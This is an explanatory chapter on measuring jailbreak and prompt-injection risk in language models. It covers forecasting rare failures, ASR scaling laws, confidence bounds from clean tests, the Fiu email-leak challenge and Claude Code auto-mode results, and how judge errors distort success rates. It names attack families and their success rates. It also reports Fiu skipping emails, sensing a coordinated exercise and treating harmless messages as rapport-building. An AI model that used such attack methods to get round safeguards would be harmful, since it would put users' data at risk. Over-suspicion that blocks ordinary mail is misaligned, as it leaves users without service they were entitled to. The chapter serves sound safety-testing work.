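The ASR@k describes attackers who keep trying the same request. A company with millions of users also needs to know whether any of a huge number of different messages will get a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the aggregate risk. If n messages arrive once each, and message i has a chance p<sub>i</sub> of a harmful answer, the aggregate risk is

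$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Suppose 100 people each pick a request at random and try it once. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for Even, All-or-nothing and Mixed alike. The average p from a single-attempt test can therefore be enough to estimate the risk from a crowd of casual attackers, even though it can't predict what one persistent attacker will achieve.

A small test can miss the risk because a few rare messages may account for most of the average success rate. If one message in 50,000 always works and the rest never do, a test of 1,000 messages has a 98% chance of finding none that work. A million messages would include about 20 that do.

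Jones and colleagues try to forecast these rare messages from the test messages that came closest to working. They estimate p for every message in a test set and take the ten highest values. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), because extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of messages. They then extend this line to forecast the highest p in a much larger set.

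Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 messages for each substance. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 messages to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 messages. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the messages. Forecasts of the aggregate risk from 1,000 messages were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

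An error of that size is too large for stating a failure rate, but a developer could use the forecasts to see that a test without failures would probably produce some at a larger scale. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute, instead of judging full answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

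SABER focuses on the hardest requests, since the attack success rate (ASR) depends on them after many attempts at a fixed set. This method focuses on the messages that work most easily. The risk across a large deployment often depends on those messages, and they may be absent from the test set.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

SABER relies on the share of resisting requests falling as a power of k, which mathematicians call polynomial. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that some attacks make it fall exponentially instead. Their formula covers both cases:

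$$1-\text{ASR@}k \approx C\,k^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu k}$$

The exponent ν has the same role as α in SABER. The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the growth is polynomial. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of success, μ is above zero and the exponential part eventually dominates. With a minimum of 1%, the exponential part is 0.37 after 100 attempts but only 0.00004 after 1,000, by which point practically every request will have succeeded at least once. A power law with an exponent of 0.3 would only halve the share of requests that have not yet succeeded between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

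Halder and colleagues found that risk grew slowly, at a polynomial rate, with the number of attempts when they used no jailbreak. Some jailbreaks produced exponential growth on weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B, while growth on a stronger OpenAI model stayed approximately polynomial under attack. They argue that under a strong enough attack, no request remains almost perfectly safe. A developer who forecasts risk from requests without a jailbreak could therefore badly underestimate the risk from attackers who use an effective one.

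Biroli disputes both laws. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. A forecast that keeps the exponent from the early attempts will therefore tend to be too low, which may be why SABER's errors tended to be underestimates. In Biroli's own model, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve and the exponent keeps rising.

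Biroli also suggests that the exponential growth comes from the limited size of the test sets. Any finite set contains one hardest request. Once attacks have succeeded on all the others, only that request's curve remains, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential part began later in the larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

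This is good evidence that a small test set can produce exponential growth by itself. It doesn't rule out the mechanism Halder and colleagues describe, since a better attack could also raise p for the hardest requests. The dispute matters little to a tester with a fixed list of requests, because the success rate on that list quickly reaches 100% either way. It matters more for claims about all the harmful requests people might make, because some may be harder than any on the list.

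### When the forecasts fail

All these calculations work only if the attempts differ from each other. If an assistant always gives the same response to the same input, 100 attempts with that input count as one. As a check, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means almost every response was different, though different refusals can still have a common cause.

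Attempts can also be related through their wording. Suppose one wording of a request in a hundred always works and the others never do. Someone who picks a wording at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success. Someone who picks a new wording at random each time has a 63% chance. Both have a 1% chance on the first attempt, so they differ in the same way as All-or-nothing and Even, but within a single request. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, warns that near-copies, fresh variations and adaptive attacks all produce different curves, and recommends that testers choose the numbers of attempts to report before they see the results. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive attacks from their method because an attacker who learns from each refusal changes p along the way. An operator can lower p by banning the account, which ends the attempts early.

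Some requests may have a p of exactly zero, for example because a filter blocks every version of them that the attack can produce. The Beta distribution doesn't allow for such requests, so SABER's forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues extend the formula so that a share π of the requests is unbreakable and the ASR levels off at 1 − π. In the earlier example, with an ASR@100 of 40% and an α of 0.3, suppose that half of the requests are unbreakable and that the α applies only to the other half. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is then 45% instead of 70%. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also describes success with a curve that levels off, although it measures the attacker's effort in computation rather than attempts. A tester can't identify unbreakable requests from failures alone, and the next section explains what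 limits a run of failures can place on p.

A fitted α applies only to the combination of attack, model, judge and test set it was measured on. On GPT-4.1-mini, with the same requests and the same judge, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.99 depending on the attack, so a developer who has measured one attack can't assume that the risk from another will grow at the same speed. New requests can also change the result. When Feng and colleagues used only 80 of their 159 requests for the fit, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, but those 80 came from the same collection as the rest. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when real users send kinds of messages that weren't in the test.

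Forecasts also become less reliable the further they go beyond the data. Kazdan and colleagues explain mathematically that one group of requests can dominate the curve for small k and another for large k, so early attempts may be almost no guide to the later slope. Biroli used 100 attempts to forecast the results of 10,000 on two models. The Beta method's estimates of the share of requests that still resisted were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9, while Biroli's own method was off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method's error barely changes the ASR when only 1% of requests still resist, but it would change it a lot if 40% did.

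Nobody has tested these methods at the scale of a major product. Jones and colleagues extrapolated up to three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets, and they note that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. Even the 10,000 attempts per request that Kazdan and colleagues used as their ground truth can't reliably measure a per-attempt success rate p below one in 10,000.

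## What a test without failures can show

In a test without failures, the safeguards stop every attack. The number of attempts then limits how large the chance p of a successful attempt can plausibly be, but the test can't prove that p is zero.

As in the previous section, n independent attempts with the same p all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p were 2%, 300 attempts would all fail only 0.2% of the time, so a tester who sees 300 failed attacks can be fairly confident that p is lower than that. If p were 1%, it would happen about 5% of the time, which is where statisticians usually draw the line. The highest p that a clean test leaves open is therefore the solution of (1 − p<sub>max</sub>)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05:

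$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It is slightly too high for small tests. For 50 attempts, it gives 6%, while the exact bound is 5.8%.

These bounds look less reassuring from the side of an attacker who can try more than once. The last column of this table puts p<sub>max</sub> into the accumulation formula from the previous section, with the same p for every request:

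| Attempts in the test, all failed | Highest p left open | Attacker's chance with 100 attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

To keep the last figure below 5%, a tester needs about 58 clean attempts for every attempt the attacker can make. If the attacker can make 100 attempts, the tester needs more than 5,800 clean ones.

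Testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below any particular bound. Replacing the 3 with 4.6 reduces the 5% to 1%. The calculation also requires attacks that weren't used to train the model. If two of 300 attacks succeed and the developer retrains the model until all 300 fail, the second run is poor evidence about other attacks.

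Companies that report no successful attacks rarely publish an upper bound on the success rate, but readers can calculate one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios with a safeguard called auto mode turned on. If those scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

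### When some attacks succeed

If x of n attempts succeed, the same reasoning gives a range with two ends. The lower end, p<sub>L</sub>, is the value at which x or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end, p<sub>U</sub>, is the value at which x or fewer would:

$$\sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

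Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, and standard software calculates it. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters checked 360 cases and found that 13 (3.6%) fell below a minimum standard of safety. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 1.9% to 6.1%.

The formula in most introductory textbooks takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For 13 out of 360 it gives 1.7% to 5.5%, which is a little too low at both ends. For a clean test it gives 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved that no attack could ever work. (The exact interval for a clean test runs up to about 3.7/n rather than 3/n, because it keeps half of the 5% for the lower end, where a clean test has no use for it.)

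Small groups make comparisons much harder. In *PresenceBench*, the raters found six failures in 72 cases under one way of running the models and one in 72 under the plain version. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, but its interval runs from −0.6 to 15.7 points, so chance could explain it. Most of the 13 failures came from a single model, DeepSeek, so the pooled failure rate of 3.6% is a poor estimate for any one model tested.

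In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft guide to automated tests. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on the federal government, the draft recommends that testers report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the test covered.

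### New requests or more repeats

A tester can make 300 attempts by trying 300 requests once each or three requests 100 times each. The formula gives a bound of 1% for both, but the second test can't support that figure for harmful requests in general. All-or-nothing, the invented assistant from the previous section, always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the rest. If the tester picks three requests at random, there is a 97% chance that it will answer none of them, however often they are repeated.

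In August 2026, Anthropic published a test result for its coding agent, Claude Code, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A firm called Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Dividing 3 by 720 gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the attack success rate, but this would be right only if ten repeats of one scenario gave as much information as ten new scenarios.

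Calculating the bound from the number of scenarios is safer. With 72 scenarios, the bound is 4.1%, and it holds however much the scenarios differ, as long as they are a random sample. Because each scenario was attempted repeatedly, this is a bound on the ASR@10. With one attempt per scenario, it would have been a bound only on the ASR@1.

When some attacks do succeed, a tester can calculate how much new requests and repeats each add. With m requests and k attempts at each, the variance of the measured average success rate is

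$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}$$

The between-request variance, σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup>, measures how much p differs between requests. The within-request variance, σ<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup>, is the average of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) and measures how much the outcome varies when the tester repeats a request. Adding new requests shrinks both terms, while repeating requests shrinks only the second.

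For any assistant with an average p of 1%, the two variances add up to 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. On Even, where every request has the same p, all of it is within requests. On All-or-nothing, all of it is between them. On Mixed, the between-request part is 0.0009 and the within-request part is 0.009. This table shows what each assistant's split does to the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, when a tester has 1,000 attempts to spend:

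| | 1,000 requests, once each | 100 requests, 10 times each | 10 requests, 100 times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Mixed | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| All-or-nothing | 0.3 points | 1.0 points | 3.1 points |

Repeats never beat new requests here, so a tester who wants only the average and can get requests for free should try each one once. But good requests are expensive. Someone with expert knowledge has to write each one and check that an assistant really should refuse it. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives the best number of repeats:

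$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\times\frac{\text{cost of a new request}}{\text{cost of an attempt}}}$$

On Mixed the first ratio is 10. If a new request costs ten times as much as an attempt, it is best to make about ten attempts at each request. If it costs 100 times as much, about 32 is best. With 100 requests on Mixed, making ten attempts at each instead of one cuts the standard error from 1.0 to 0.4 points. Even a million attempts at each would leave it at 0.3, and only new requests would lower it further.

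All this assumes that the tester wants to know about harmful requests beyond those in the test. NIST's statistical guide AI 800-3, published in February 2026, separates two aims. NIST's *New Report* defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed set, the between-request term drops out because the tester already has every request of interest, so only repeats can add precision. This applies to a developer who wants to know whether an update has weakened the assistant on the same 200 requests. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population.

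The relative size of the two variances depends on the questions. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered more consistently across repeats on questions about simple tables than on questions about logical fallacies, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. By the formula, new questions help a tester more on the tables and repeats help more on the fallacies, which can't be seen from the average score alone.

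Measuring the split takes at least two attempts at each request. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) criticises nearly all AI evaluations for measuring variation between inputs but neglecting variation between responses to the same input. A sensible plan is to run a small pilot with a few repeats, estimate both variances, and then choose m and k for the main test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, calls the pilot a "G-study" and the design a "D-study". If no attack succeeds in the pilot, both estimates are zero and the formula is useless. The tester must then take the variances from an older model or a stronger attack, or use 3/m instead.

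Results on other requests can also sharpen the estimate for a single one. Judged alone, a request that has resisted 100 attempts could still have a p of up to 3%. But if the tester knows that p follows a Beta distribution across requests, the update rule that Feng and colleagues use adds the number of failed attempts to β. For a request from Mixed, where α is 0.1 and β is 9.9, the expected p after 100 failed attempts is 0.1/110, or about 0.09%. This large gain in precision comes entirely from assuming that the new request belongs to the same distribution as the others.

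### Twenty languages at once

Testers often divide a test into small groups, such as languages, and look for the strong and weak ones. Suppose that an assistant is equally weak in 20 languages, with attacks succeeding 5% of the time in each, and that a tester makes 50 independent attempts per language. The chance that a given language comes out clean is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 7.7%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

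$$1-(1-0.95^{50})^{20} \approx 80\%$$

Chance can also make a language look bad. Slightly more than half the time, at least one of the 20 will show six or more successes, a rate of 12% or higher. A report on this test could easily describe one language as perfectly safe and another as having a serious problem when chance produced both results. If the developer then moved its safety work from the first language to the second, it would be responding to a difference that does not exist.

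The bound for the clean language is still correct on its own, because 50 clean attempts give an upper bound of 5.8% and the true rate is 5%. But each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and with 20 bounds those chances add up. To be 95% confident in all 20, the tester can divide the 5% by 20 and use 0.0025 in place of 0.05 in the formula, which raises the bound for 50 clean attempts to 11%. Lowering the bound to 1% in every language would take about 600 clean attempts in each, or 12,000 in total.

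Another option, which takes less testing, is to analyse the languages together. NIST's guide recommends considering models that estimate an overall level and the variation around it together, and NIST applied one to a multilingual benchmark. Such a model typically pulls the estimate for a small group towards the average, so a language with no successes in 50 attempts would get an estimate between 0% and 5%. However, if the tester has made only a few attempts in a language with a real weakness, the model may pull that language's estimate towards the average too.

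### The attacks that nobody sampled

Every bound so far applies to attacks drawn at random from the same source as the test's, but an attacker doesn't draw attacks at random. A random test can easily miss a rare attack that always works, such as the one message in 50,000 in the earlier example. The test's bound will still be correct, because it limits only the average p, but someone who finds that attack can succeed every time by reusing it.

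Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate for a particular threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which goals attackers have and how often, and what resources and information they work with. A report that all 300 attempts failed only describes the test. Testers who conclude that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed are making an inference, much as doctors do when they use the results of a trial to predict how other patients will respond. To conclude that the assistant is safe, testers also have to argue that the attacks in the test resemble the ones it will face. They need that argument however many more attempts they run from the same source.

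In August 2026, soon after Claude Code's clean result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack from outside the test's sample. He said it had worked in three of five runs against Opus 5 in auto mode, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The exact interval for three out of five is very wide, from 15% to 95%, but even its lower end is far above the 4.1% upper bound from the 72 scenarios. The two results are compatible because the bound applies to a typical scenario of the kind that Trajectory Labs wrote, while Rehberger was looking for an attack that worked.

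### Six thousand failed emails

The largest public test without a failure has the same limit. In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited anyone to email Fiu, an AI assistant that could read a file of secrets, and try to make it leak them. Fiu used Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security instructions, and ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model handle tasks such as email. In June, Irarrázaval reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026) that more than 2,000 people had sent over 6,000 emails and that the secrets had never leaked.

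If those emails were independent attempts, the bound on p is 3/6,000, or 0.05%. Someone who sent 100 more emails of the same kind would have at most a 5% chance of success.

But the emails weren't independent tests. At first Fiu read them in batches, and obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval later changed the setup so that Fiu read each email in a fresh context. Irarrázaval's earlier report, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), describes how Fiu began to skip emails after a few hundred attacks and needed several restarts. Around the 500th email, Fiu noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant handling an ordinary inbox wouldn't have just read hundreds of attacks.

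Fiu was also suspicious of harmless messages. When someone sent congratulations because the challenge had reached the top of the website Hacker News, Fiu replied that this could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. The challenge counted only leaks, so an assistant that ignored every email would also have had a perfect score.

The participants had little chance to learn from their failures, because most sent single messages and got no reply. Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply without approval, since replying to everyone would have cost too much. The challenge's page, hackmyclaw (2026), describes this rule as only an instruction in the prompt, so an attacker could in principle have talked Fiu out of it. The rule made the task harder than a conversation, because an email had to get Fiu to reply as well as reveal the secret. Irarrázaval considers an attacker who exchanges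 20 emails with an assistant more dangerous than one who sends 20 separate ones.

The result also applies only to the model and setting tested. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Even with those safeguards, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. A test that finds no failures in an email assistant therefore doesn't show that an assistant using the same model to operate a computer would resist attacks.

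There are still reasons to take the challenge seriously. Irarrázaval had expected prompt injection to be much easier. If casual attacks worked even 1% of the time, 6,000 emails should have produced about 60 leaks, and dependence between the emails is unlikely to fully explain why there were none. Even if the emails were equivalent to only 100 independent attempts, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3%. Not all the senders were naive, since some impersonated people with authority or invented security incidents, and several switched languages. Irarrázaval also saw that the model's reasoning repeatedly referred to the security instructions, which suggests that the instructions helped prevent leaks.

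The lack of replies may also matter less than it seems, because Irarrázaval published Fiu's configuration. A determined participant could have built a copy to practise on, though nobody knows how many did. The challenge is good evidence that a stranger with a clever email will usually fail against this setup, but weak evidence about someone who prepares for weeks.

Irarrázaval was more optimistic after the challenge but still wouldn't give an AI agent unlimited permissions. In a June 2026 post about it, Willison agreed that training against prompt injection seems to have made these attacks much harder. Willison still advised against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't show that a more sophisticated one would fail.

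## How errors in judging responses distort repeated tests

In Irarrázaval's email challenge, success was easy to recognise because the secrets either leaked or they didn't. Most tests have no such clear sign and depend on a judge. Judges make mistakes, which the formulas in the last two sections don't account for, and a test with many attempts gives them many chances to make one.

### What each judge counts as success

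The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I can't help with that". A response that contains none of them counts as a successful attack. This method costs almost nothing to run and always classifies the same response the same way, but it also counts nonsense and refusals phrased in other words as successes.

Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, describes one from the HarmBench test suite that checks whether a response is an instance of a given harmful behaviour. Some testers have instead used classifiers that detect toxic language. Mu points out that these measure something different, since a response can be toxic without answering the request, and harmful answers can be neutral in tone.

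Many testers now give a general-purpose language model a scoring guide. One such guide, StrongREJECT, asks whether the response refuses (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and how specific (s) and convincing (c) it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

so a refusal gets 0 and a fully specific and convincing answer gets 1. Other guides draw the line elsewhere. JailbreakRadar accepts incomplete or fictionalised help, while JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. Two such judges can disagree about a response without either having made a mistake.

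Human labellers also need a definition of a harmful response. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's full report on its tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) required specific, actionable guidance, such as process steps or quantities. Anyone who validates a judge against human labels should check that the labellers and the judge used the same definition.

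### Two error rates

Once the definition is fixed, a judge can go wrong in two ways. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags as successes. If α is the true success rate, then

$$\text{expected measured rate} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Their example gives the true rate, the accuracy and the measured rates, which together determine the two error rates:

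| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

A developer who checked only the judge's accuracy would see the same figure for both systems and conclude that A is safer.

Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

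False positives distort the measured success rate most when the assistant is well defended, because nearly all attacks fail and the judge could wrongly flag any of those failures. Suppose that 1% of attacks succeed, and that the judge flags 90% of successful attacks and 5% of failed ones. The measured success rate is then about 6%, and roughly 85% of the flagged responses are false alarms.

Published error rates vary widely. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared two judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. A phrase list had an FPR of 53.2%, against 4.8% for GPT-4 with a scoring guide, and both missed 13.2% of the real successes. Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled English responses. The best, JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, had FPRs of 5.8% and 3.9%. (The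 first figure comes from data that JADES's own developers published.)

A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction, which in the terms used here is

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives 50% for both systems in the example, but only if the tester uses each system's own error rates. Applying A's error rates to B gives 73%, which widens the gap between the systems from 14 points before correction to 23 points after it.

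*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem when judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's TPR minus FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. For these questions, a comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models ranked the weaker one higher with high confidence. The correction also divides by TPR minus FPR, so it is unstable when that difference is small. Replacing a poor judge is usually better than correcting its results.

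### False alarms add up

ASR@k counts a request as broken if the judge flags any of its k responses. False alarms therefore accumulate just as real successes do. For an assistant that never gives harmful help, the expected ASR@k is

$$1-(1-\text{FPR})^k$$

if the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of responses will mark 63% of these perfectly safe requests as broken after 100 attempts.

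| Judge's FPR | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 4.8% | 5% | 39% | 99% |

The table is a worst case in two respects. First, if the judge always misreads the same few requests, further attempts add few false alarms, as with All-or-nothing in the earlier example. Second, the published FPRs often come from samples with many ambiguous responses, and a judge should do better on short, plain refusals. But even a small FPR can produce a curve that rises with k and looks like growing risk. A forecasting method such as SABER works from the counts of flagged responses, so it extrapolates the false alarms along with the real successes.

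The last column stays at 5% only if the judge raises no more than about one false alarm in 2,000 failed attacks. By the rule for clean tests, showing this would require people to label nearly 6,000 responses to failed attacks and find no false alarms. Few testers can pay for that much labelling for every system and language, so it is usually cheaper to have people check the responses that the judge flags.

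False alarms can also hide real successes, because many attacks stop at the first flagged response. A program could stop on a false alarm at attempt 40, for example, and never reach a real success at attempt 200. Hughes and colleagues therefore had to filter out common false alarms, for example by ignoring responses that were 50 words or fewer or nearly identical to the request.

The largest human check of flagged responses found that most were false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 responses to five kinds of attack on four open models. A StrongREJECT classifier had flagged all of them as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. That result is weak evidence of how they would do on ordinary refusals, because every response in the set had already looked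 harmful enough for the classifier to flag it.

The false alarms also changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, an attack that sends many randomly altered versions of each request had the highest success rate according to the judge. It fell to last place when *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed. (Hughes and colleagues, who used an attack of this kind, had people check the flagged responses, so their results don't need the same discount.)

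This correction can be too large when a request has several flagged responses, because one correct flag is enough to show that the request was broken. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being correct, the chance that the request was really broken would be 22% with one flagged response and 92% with ten. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. Adding more judges helped less, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

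### Missed successes

A judge can also make an unsafe assistant look safe. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models label the same 900 responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 responses, Llama 3.1 8B labelled none as compliance, missing all 128 that a stronger reference judge had labelled that way. The two judges still gave the same label 78% of the time because both recognised the obvious refusals, which made up most of the responses, so the overall agreement rate concealed these misses.

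The smaller judges seem to have judged responses by their style. The scoring guide described evasion as retreating into fiction or a general overview, and several of the attacks asked for harmful content in those forms. As a free check, Bin Safi suggests printing how often the judge used each label. A count of 180 evasive responses and no compliant ones is a good reason to check whether the evasive ones were mislabeled.

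Human raters found even more compliance than the reference judge did. They rated samples of about 90 to 100 responses from each of the two sets. With the samples weighted to represent the whole sets, the raters' compliance rates were 27.1% and 28.2%, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the reference judge on the same samples. The raters used a somewhat different guide, so not all of this gap is error.

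Current tests of leading models have this problem too. Timm and colleagues combined three automatic scores and counted an attack as successful only if all three were high enough. On 600 responses labelled by people, this method had a false positive rate of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber, so comparing the two domains would make biology look safer than it is.

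Repeated attempts can make up for the judge's random misses. If 5% of attempts succeed and the judge misses a random 24% of the successes, the chance of at least one flagged success in 100 attempts falls only from 99.4% to 97.9%. Repeated attempts don't help if the judge can't recognise a certain kind of harmful answer at all.

Misses also weaken the bounds from clean tests. After 300 attempts without a flagged response, the 1% bound applies only to successes that the judge would flag. The bound on all successes is 1% divided by the judge's TPR, which gives 1.3% for a judge that flags 76% of them. On the first of Bin Safi's two sets, Llama 3.1 8B flagged only 8 of the 152 responses that the reference judge found compliant. With that TPR, the bound after 300 clean attempts would be 19%.

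### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge can change a comparison of attacks. They ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), with the same 50 harmful requests for each. They then applied a phrase list, a trained classifier and a Qwen3 30B model that followed the StrongREJECT guide and counted scores above 0.5 as successes. These are the average success rates over the three models:

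| Attack | Phrase list | Classifier | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated refinement by an attacker model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fictional story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Computed string of extra text | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Evolutionary search for a prompt | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
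| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of earlier compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Of the eight attacks, translation ranked first under the phrase list and the classifier but last under the scoring model. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response gives the attacker nothing new, but the phrase list counts it as a success because it contains no refusal. The attack also used four languages per request, and one response without a refusal phrase was enough for the phrase list to count a success.

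The judges can't be ranked simply from lenient to strict. The classifier recorded no successes for the fictional story, while the scoring model recorded a 37.3% success rate. Without human labels for each response, it isn't possible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from error and how much from different definitions of success.

The scoring model isn't a neutral reference either, because nobody has validated it for this task and the same Qwen3 model also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided the attacker model's refinements. The persuasion attack scored 100% on Vicuna under this judge and 18% under the classifier. The attacks also had different numbers of attempts, so the table is better evidence of how the judges differ than of which attack works best.

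The choice of judge matters as much in the repeat experiment described earlier, in which Llama 2 7B received each request 100 times without any attack. The scoring model found at least one success for 50% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the phrase list for 100%. With one attempt per request, even the phrase list had found none. Some of the 100 answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request, which the phrase list can't distinguish from help. The manual check put the share at about 42%. It relied on one author's sense of what counted as success, but it supports the view that repetition exposed real failures and that the phrase list more than doubled their apparent number.

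### Judges in other languages

A judge that works in English may do worse in other languages. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from several countries tested two open models in ten languages and had people check the judge model in each one. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite. A list of refusal phrases translated from English could miss these refusals and count them as successful attacks. In Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, responses sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions, which a judge could mistake for refusals. Vij and colleagues concluded that human oversight is still necessary, though they noted that annotators sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second reading.

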